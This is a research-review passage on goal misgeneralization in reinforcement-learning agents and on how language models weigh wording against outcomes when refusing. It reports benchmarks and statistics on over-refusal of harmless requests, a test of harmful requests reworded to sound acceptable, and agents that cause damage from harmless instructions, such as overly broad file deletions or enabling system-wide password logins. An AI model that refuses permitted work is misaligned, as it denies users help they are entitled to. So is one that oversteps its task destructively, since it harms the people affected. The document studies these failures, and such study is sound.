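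In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a more specific cause. They first noticed that shrinking the images made line-shaped objects invisible to the agent about half the time, but gems only about 20 percent of the time. They removed this difference, used pure colours and reduced the maze to 5 by 5 cells. These changes cut the computing time per agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

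The first 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

The reason seems to be that a digital image stores yellow as full red plus full green. An agent can find a yellow line through either channel and earn the same reward. If it uses the green channel, it sees a green line much like the one it trained on, while a red line is hard to see. On black backgrounds, about half the agents preferred a red line to a green one, and the rest preferred green. This preference explained 56 percent of the variance in their choices between a yellow gem and a red line.

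Testing a few agents can give the wrong impression of a training method. In one batch, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether anyone could predict an agent's choices from its training. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps.

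The 12 objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Twelve agents each trained on one object. In a second stage, copies of each agent trained on one of the eight red or black objects, which made 108 agents in all. Further training sequences, which included unrewarded distractor objects, brought the total to 298.

After training, each agent faced mazes with two objects. Adding green and two new shapes gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Training had given the agents no reason to have consistent preferences among all these objects, but mostly they did. Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

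$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

This rules out circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73 percent of these held-out pairs.

Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But the pattern depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red objects. Each agent had only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed can reverse such preferences, so the results don't show that shape generally outweighs colour.

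Early goals often persisted. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger in the second stage, and it learned less about the new feature. An agent that already sought red objects, for example, developed a much weaker preference for crosses when it then trained on a red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences.

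To predict these patterns, Brown and Young simulate training with far fewer numbers than the 4.8 million in each agent's network. They describe an object by a list $f$ of ten features, four colours and six shapes, each marked 1 if present and 0 if not. The object's value to the agent is

$$v = f \cdot S w$$

where $w$ is a list of ten numbers that changes during training. The fixed matrix $S$ sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the value of others. When the goal is the only object present, the simulated agent reaches it with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. Each training stage adjusts $w$ to increase

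$$J = p + \tau h(p)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of $p$, which is highest when $p$ is one half, and $\tau$ stops the agent from becoming completely reliable. The adjustment ends when $v = 1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so the goal ends up with a value of 1.43 and the simulated agent reaches it 81 percent of the time. At the start of the next stage, $w$ keeps its values from the last one.

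We can use the fitted numbers to calculate the model's predictions for the red cross and the blue diamond. Reaching an object with a value of 0 is as attractive as reaching none.

| Object | Value after red cross only | Value after blue diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | 0.57 | 2.21 |
| Red diamond | −0.94 | 0.39 |
| Blue diamond | −1.80 | 1.17 |

The second stage raises the red cross to 1.43 but lowers the blue diamond only from 1.43 to 1.17, because the two objects share no features. The model also predicts that the two-stage agent will prefer a blue cross, which it has never seen, to either object it trained on. Designers who tested the agent only on its latest goal would miss both effects.

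The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Its prediction error (KL divergence) was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing and 0.092 for scores fitted separately to each agent's observed choices. A version that considered only the last goal had an error of 0.204. A version that ignored the order of the goals had an error of 0.153, almost the same as the full model's, so order explains little of the overall variation. When Brown and Young fitted the model to one-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage agents, its error was 0.185, about half that of guessing.

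The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 percent of clear cases, or 79.0 percent after leaving out episodes where the agent reached neither object. Brown and Young tested only one network design and one training algorithm, in simple mazes. They have not shown that the model works for longer training sequences or for goals whose value is not a sum across features.

Old preferences can persist when later training doesn't test them, just as the data didn't separate the two encoders. The second stage contains no blue diamonds, so a preference for them doesn't lower the agent's reward. An encoder trained on the consequences in that stage would also have no evidence against that preference.

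### Choosing levels that expose the wrong goal

If the problem is missing evidence, designers can look for training situations that provide it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this by measuring regret, which is how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible return in a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

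A policy that runs to the corner of a maze has no regret if the cheese is there, but high regret if the cheese is somewhere else it could easily have reached. An adversary (a program that searches for high-regret levels) will therefore tend to find levels where the two goals conflict, even if nobody has specified the wrong goal.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict in 1 percent of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, so a training process that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce that policy. If the goals conflict in every level after training, and pursuing the wrong one lowers the return by more than 0.5 each time, the policy's average loss rises from at most 0.01 to more than 0.5.

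The second theorem concerns policies that minimize the worst expected regret over all possible mixtures $\Lambda$ of levels:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

If levels are fully observable, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within 0.01 of that minimum therefore has an expected regret of at most 0.01 on every mixture of levels, including the one used after training. If levels are only partly observable, the guarantee is weaker because even the best policy may have some regret.

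Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. The table shows the approximate share of training levels that had to distinguish the two goals for ordinary training on randomly drawn levels to reliably produce the intended behaviour.

| Game | Intended goal | Competing goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
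| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

They compared this with two methods that train on high-regret levels. One saves these levels and replays them, and the other also edits them to make similar ones. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every version of both methods found the intended goal with only 1 percent of levels distinguishing the two goals. When the editing method could calculate regret exactly, it did well in all three games even with only 0.001 percent of levels distinguishing the goals. If none of the original levels did, it could succeed only if its edits could create levels that did.

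In practice, a program has to estimate the best possible return, and its estimate can be wrong. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If the program uses the agent's best past result as its estimate, it calculates zero regret when the agent opens one chest, even though the agent misses two. In the keys-and-chests game, the editing method with such estimates did worse than ordinary training on random levels.

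Changing the training levels can distinguish the two goals when a new loss cannot. In the simplified CoinRun, an adversary could put the coin behind the agent, which would add the missing situation to the training data. The encoder $\phi_{\text{end}}$ would then give the two situations a distance of 0 where the metric requires 0.181, so a distance loss would penalize it, as would losses for value estimation and reward prediction.

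The way data is collected can also change what an encoder learns, even when the loss stays the same. Bastankhah and colleagues trained an encoder to identify the first action an agent took on its way from one observation to a later one. The agent moved through a maze, and its observations included an irrelevant random number. When only 5 percent of the policy's behaviour depended on that number, the encoder largely ignored it. When 40 or 80 percent did, the encoder increasingly recorded the number, because the number helped identify the action.

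### Harm that the reward leaves out

Minimax regret requires a reliable reward in the levels that separate the goals. If the reward omits something that matters, more varied levels won't help, and a consequence-based encoder may learn to discard that information.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a garden and earns a reward of 1 for each metre towards the door. In one situation there is grass ahead, and in the other there is a flower bed. The robot moves equally fast over both, and either way it reaches the same path on the far side. Trampled flowers affect neither its later rewards nor its movement. Driving on then gives a distance of

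$$d = 0.1 \times |1 - 1| + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$$

and if every other action also has matching results, the metric treats the grass and the flower bed as identical. An encoder that matched it perfectly would merge them, however many gardens the robot had crossed. If trampling the flowers reduced the reward for that metre to 0.5, the distance would be $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, and the metric would keep the situations apart.

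The guarantee that nearby states have similar value does not protect the flowers, because it applies only to the reward as written. Minimizing regret does not protect them either, because a robot that crosses every flower bed at full speed has no regret under that reward. The adversary is therefore not rewarded for choosing gardens with flower beds in the way.

If the owner later adds a penalty for trampled flowers, retraining only the policy will not be enough, because the encoder represents the two kinds of ground the same way.

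In a simple case of this effect, the maze encoder lost track of one coordinate after the reward stopped depending on it. Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that such encoders suit a known, fixed reward better than they suit general training for tasks that may change. Their alternative, empowerment, tends to preserve information about whatever the agent can control, which might include the state of the flowers. The robot would still need to learn from another source that it should not trample them.

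Designers can also train the encoder to predict things outside the reward, such as damage to property or how close people are. This helps only with harms that someone has thought to record. Keeping more of the image also protects against harms nobody thought to record, but it retains more of the irrelevant detail that consequence-based training is meant to remove.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested directly whether consequence-based encoders reduce goal misgeneralization. Bastankhah and colleagues came closest with their maze experiment, but they measured what information the encoder kept and did not give the agent a choice between two goals. The tests with changing backgrounds changed how scenes looked but kept the same goal.

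A direct test could use CoinRun or the small mazes and independently vary how the encoder learns and how often the coin is away from the end of a training level. The encoder could learn from value estimates alone, with self-prediction, with an explicit distance, or by reconstructing images. The share of levels with the coin away from the end could range from zero to 10 percent. Everything else should stay the same, including network size and the normalization of representations, since normalization alone produced large gains in earlier comparisons.

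Each combination would need many random seeds, because rare outliers appeared among the 512 maze agents. Using the 5-by-5 mazes would keep the compute manageable. Researchers should compare how often agents reach a visible coin with how often they reach an invisible one, since an agent can reach the coin by luck. They should also check that the agents still avoid obstacles, because an agent that has learned the right goal may miss the coin through poor skills.

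CoinRun gives reward only for the coin. An agent trained with a distance loss might therefore miss the coin because its representations collapse when rewards are rare, as Liang and colleagues describe, even if the metric could have separated the two goals. Measuring the spread of the representations would show whether they had collapsed.

Researchers could test whether the fault lies in the encoder or the policy by freezing each trained encoder and training a new policy with it on levels where the coins have been moved. If the new policy finds the coins, the encoder kept their position and the old policy failed to use it. If the new policy can't find them but a policy with a fresh encoder can, the original encoder probably lost the information.

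With no moved coins in training, the two-encoder argument predicts no dependable advantage for a distance loss, though the loss might happen to favour one cue over the other. It would be more informative to test agents trained with the coin moved in some share of levels between zero and the 2 percent that helped so much in CoinRun. A distance loss compares pairs of situations, so it can compare each rare moved coin with many ordinary ones, and the agent might learn more from it. If agents with a distance loss found the coin reliably at 0.1 percent, and agents with self-prediction needed 1 percent, that would be good evidence that the explicit distance reduces goal misgeneralization. If both needed the same share, designers would do better to look for levels that separate the goals.

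## Language models that respond to wording instead of outcome

In most of the examples that teach language models to refuse harmful requests, alarming words and harmful outcomes probably occur together, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun. But either can occur without the other. "How to kill a Python process?" shares a word with requests about violence, yet the answer only stops a computer program. A request for dangerous instructions can also use mild language.

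A language model receives text as a sequence of symbols, so wording is only an analogue of perceptual appearance. The outcome also usually depends on what a person does with the answer. Both errors still have counterparts. A model is over-sensitive if it explains how to "stop" a program but refuses to explain how to "kill" one, and over-invariant if it answers a mildly worded harmful request as readily as a harmless one.

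### Crossing wording with outcome

*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem consequence-blindness, meaning that models rely on surface signals and reason poorly about what their answers would lead to. Its benchmark, CB-Bench, has 600 requests in 150 groups of four. Each request combines a background, which makes the asker sound innocent or alarming, with a question whose answer would be harmless or harmful. For an example about picking locks, the table shows who is asking in each case and which response the benchmark counts as correct.

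| | Asks about the law on lockpicks | Asks for the steps to pick a lock |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent background | Criminology student: answer | Trainee locksmith: refuse |
| Alarming background | Someone who has picked neighbours' locks: answer | Someone planning to enter a flat: refuse |

GPT-4o, a language model, labeled each response as a refusal or not and rated its helpfulness and harmfulness from 1 to 5. On 100 sampled responses, its refusal labels matched human labels 79 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 84 percent of the time.

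The first error rate is the chance that a model answers a harmful question with an innocent background, given that it refuses the same question with an alarming background. The over-refusal rate is the chance that it refuses a harmless question with an alarming background, given that it answers the same question with an innocent background. A combined score weights the first rate by how harmful the answers were and the second by how unhelpful the refusals were. The table shows both rates for six of the 12 open models.

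| Model | Refused: alarming but harmless (%) | Answered: mild but harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 64.57 | 17.86 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 57.45 | 18.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.80 | 17.24 |
| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 38.19 | 20.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.49 | 68.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.67 | 83.78 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that training models to reason makes them over-refuse more often. The two versions of Qwen3-30B fit this conclusion, but four of the six reasoning models over-refused less than 10 percent of the time.

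The benchmark's labels are also debatable. A person's purpose is evidence about the outcome, so a model that helps the trainee locksmith may be weighing consequences. The harmless questions typically ask about laws or ethics, while the harmful ones ask for instructions, so a model could get many of the questions right by noticing a word such as "law".

### Moving one threshold

The models that rarely refused harmless questions tended to answer many harmful ones. Consequence-blindness could produce this trade-off, but so could a single refusal threshold applied to a noisy estimate of harm.

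Suppose a model's estimate of harm averages 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. If the model refuses everything above 0.5, it refuses 31 percent of harmless requests and answers 31 percent of harmful ones. If the threshold is lowered to 0, it refuses 50 percent of harmless requests and answers 16 percent of harmful ones. If the threshold is raised to 1, it refuses 16 percent of harmless requests and answers 50 percent of harmful ones. The model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones is the same at all three thresholds.

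Signal detection theory separates the two factors. If a model refuses a share $H$ of harmful requests and a share $F$ of harmless ones, its separation $d'$ and threshold $c$ are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model tells the two kinds of request apart better, and a lower $c$ means that it refuses more of both.

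For the CB-Bench results, these formulas give Llama-3-8B-Instruct a separation of 0.55 and a threshold of −0.65, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B a separation of 0.38 and a threshold of 1.17. The two models make opposite errors mainly because their thresholds differ. The calculation is rough, because each model's rates cover a different set of questions. Separation also varied across the 12 models, from 0.38 to 1.13, so thresholds don't fully explain the differences in their errors.

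In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested the threshold explanation on 13 models. They kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. The average threshold was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models had a lower threshold with the refusing prompts. After accounting for other factors, the type of prompt explained 29 percent of the variance in thresholds but only 8 percent of the variance in separation. The choice of model explained 91 percent of the variance in separation. The evidence on frontier models is limited because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 requests.

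*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how even an image with no content can shift the refusal threshold of models that accept both pictures and text.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a similar shift at much lower error rates. Without a system prompt, the model responded safely to 94.67 percent of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones on sensitive subjects. With the claude.ai system prompt, it responded safely to 99.53 percent of the harmful requests and refused 0.34 percent of the harmless ones. Over-refusal has therefore become rare in at least one frontier model, although these tests did not combine different backgrounds with different questions as CB-Bench does. The tests also left out the separate classifiers that screen requests in actual use. Those classifiers blocked more defensive coding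 work than the ones for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also found the trade-off in cybersecurity tests of coding agents, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more often.

### Changing the words alone

When a model answers a question with one background and refuses it with another, the background must have changed the model's estimate of harm, unless the difference is random. A threshold does not explain the difference. To test whether a single word can have this effect, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, replaced one word with a synonym in harmless requests that models had refused. Across eight small open models, refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing a word that the researchers expected to have no effect changed refusals by at most 2 points.

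Adding one unrelated alarming word to harmful requests that all eight models had answered also raised refusals by 10 to 49 points. One model refused more often even when, in a separate chat, it could correctly identify the word as out of place. These experiments are better evidence of reliance on wording than CB-Bench, because the changed words give no information about the asker's purpose.

The harm in a request can still matter more than its wording. In one test in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words. It refused 59 percent of harmless requests that sounded alarming and 8 percent of those that did not. Because the model refused every harmful request, the test could not show whether alarming words make it more likely to refuse them, but wording had only a small effect on harmful requests in another model with a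 lower refusal rate.

Models may respond to a request's overall resemblance to harmful ones as well as to individual words. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks, in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained attack vocabulary and 11.2 percent of the others. The requests also differed in other ways, so this gap does not measure the effect of vocabulary alone.

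Campbell and colleagues then tried to predict refusals from text embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Given one refused and one answered request, a classifier that used embeddings ranked the refused one higher 83 percent of the time. A classifier that used only attack vocabulary and claims of authorization did so 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On average, 32.7 percent of a refused request's ten nearest neighbours were also refused, compared with 12.3 percent of an answered request's. When the researchers removed statements that the work was authorized from the requests that contained them, refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent.

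### Knowing the outcome and using it

A model might rely on wording because it has no information about the outcome, or because it has the information but does not use it. To find out which, Wu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input. Its training examples were either alarmingly worded and harmful or mildly worded and harmless, so it could have learned to detect wording or outcome. They tested it on requests where the two conflict. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe sorted nearly all of these by outcome, but it did worse in the early and late layers.

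This suggests that the model represents the outcome but does not consistently act on it. The driving planner similarly detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to continue at full speed. But the probe may have learned to separate questions about the law from requests for instructions.

Wu and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how much each input word influenced the start of the response. After they trained the model to reason about consequences, the question had significantly more influence than the background, as they had intended. Versions of the model with other training or none did not show this difference. However, gradients measure only the effect of very small changes to the input, and neither analysis altered the model's representation of the outcome to see whether its response would change.

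### Training models to reason about consequences

For this training, Wu and colleagues built CS-Chain-4k, a set of 4,000 requests with model-written responses that begin with reasoning about the real-world effects of answering. They compared it with SafeChain-4k, which contains ordinary safety reasoning about requests from the same pool, and with a version of SafeChain-4k without the reasoning. The table shows the CB-Bench results for two models, in percent.

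| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: refused harmless | Qwen2.5-7B: answered harmful | Mistral-7B: refused harmless | Mistral-7B: answered harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 26.0 | 60.6 | 17.3 | 70.1 |
| No reasoning | 68.8 | 14.8 | 74.2 | 8.7 |
| Ordinary safety reasoning | 55.0 | 19.5 | 52.9 | 24.6 |
| Reasoning about consequences | 53.2 | 16.7 | 51.3 | 20.0 |

Consequence training made both models answer far fewer harmful questions, but it also at least doubled their over-refusal. By the formulas above, it raised separation from about 0.4 to between 0.8 and 0.9 and lowered the threshold by 1.0 to 1.2. Much of the apparent safety gain therefore came from refusing more questions of all kinds. Consequence training's advantage over ordinary safety reasoning was at most 4.6 percentage points, and Wu and colleagues give no error ranges for these results.

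The paper reports error ranges for other benchmarks. Qwen answered 18.6 ± 1.2 percent of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench after consequence training and 22.1 ± 1.1 percent after ordinary safety training. Mistral answered 15.9 ± 1.0 and 22.2 ± 1.0 percent. The ranges don't overlap for either model. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests with alarming words, Mistral answered 67.9 ± 2.0 percent after consequence training and 62.4 ± 0.9 percent after ordinary training. These ranges don't overlap either, but Qwen's ranges on XSTest do.

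The test that comes closest to measuring consequence-blindness uses harmful requests reworded to sound acceptable, and on it the ranges overlapped for both models. On two other kinds of attempted misuse, consequence training had a clear advantage for Mistral but not for Qwen. Part of that advantage may come from the quality of the examples, because the model that wrote the responses in CS-Chain-4k was much larger than the one that wrote those in SafeChain-4k.

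### Agents whose actions have outcomes

Testers can only estimate what a model's answer to a benchmark question might lead to, but they can observe the result when an agent runs commands or edits files. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models that followed the rules in text could take risky actions once they had tools, even with the same prompts and policies. The paper separately measures what an agent writes, what it attempts and what happens, because an outside safeguard can block the harm while the agent keeps trying.

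In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for harmless instructions that lead agents to cause damage. In one example, the user wants an account with restricted access, and the agent enables password logins for the whole system. Their program slightly rewords an ordinary task, runs the agent, and uses the result to choose the next wording. For Claude Opus 4.5, it found a wording that led to harm from about 86 percent of 120 starting points, according to an automatic judge. People who checked a sample of such verdicts confirmed 79.5 percent of them.

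Vague requests to clean up files, for instance, led to overly broad deletions. On seven other agents, 35 to 54 percent of 117 human-verified instructions caused harm in at least one of three runs. An instruction that sounds harmless and is given without harmful intent can therefore still lead an agent to a harmful action. These rates don't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because the program searched for wordings that would cause it.

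An automated evaluation in 2026, *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, attributed 9 of 12 cases of negative side effects to insufficient reasoning about consequences. *CASEL* (2026) proposes checking an agent's actions more closely when an error would cause a greater loss. In its example, a search and an irreversible transfer each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong, so a check based only on uncertainty would treat them alike. But if a failed search loses 1 unit and a wrong transfer loses 1,000, the expected losses are 0.2 and 200.

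### Memories that resemble the present

Agents that keep records of past tasks usually look up the records whose embeddings are closest to the new task and use them as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output, including its mistakes. The table shows success rates in percent for three agents that started with 100 to 180 records.

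| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every attempt | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Only attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

All three agents did worse when they stored every attempt than when they stored nothing new, though the third did only slightly worse. An agent that copies a bad record can store the result as another bad record, so errors spread. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes the same cycle in agents that store general lessons instead of records. The agents in that study did better when they kept the original actions and outcomes and worked out new guidance for each task.

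Retrieval by similarity can also miss relevant memories. *Jetriever* (2026) gives an example in which the fact that macarons contain almond flour links a question to the relevant memory. A note about a nut allergy, for instance, might share no words with a question about macarons.

Some newer systems learn which memories help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, give each memory a usefulness value $Q$. After a task that used the memory earns a reward $r$, the value moves part of the way towards it:

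$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha (r - Q)$$

For a new task, the system first selects memories that are similar enough, then ranks them by

$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{similarity} + \lambda \times Q$$

with both quantities rescaled to a common range. Suppose one memory scores 2 for similarity and −1 for usefulness, and another scores 1 for both. Similarity alone picks the first, but equal weighting picks the second, by 1 to 0.5. In tests on operating-system tasks, equal weighting worked best. With similarity alone, the agent kept retrieving memories that looked relevant but did not help, and with usefulness alone, its performance became unstable.

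Like encoders trained on behavioural metrics, this method misses harms that the reward leaves out. If an agent finishes a task by deleting files that someone needed, its memory of doing so could still gain a high value.
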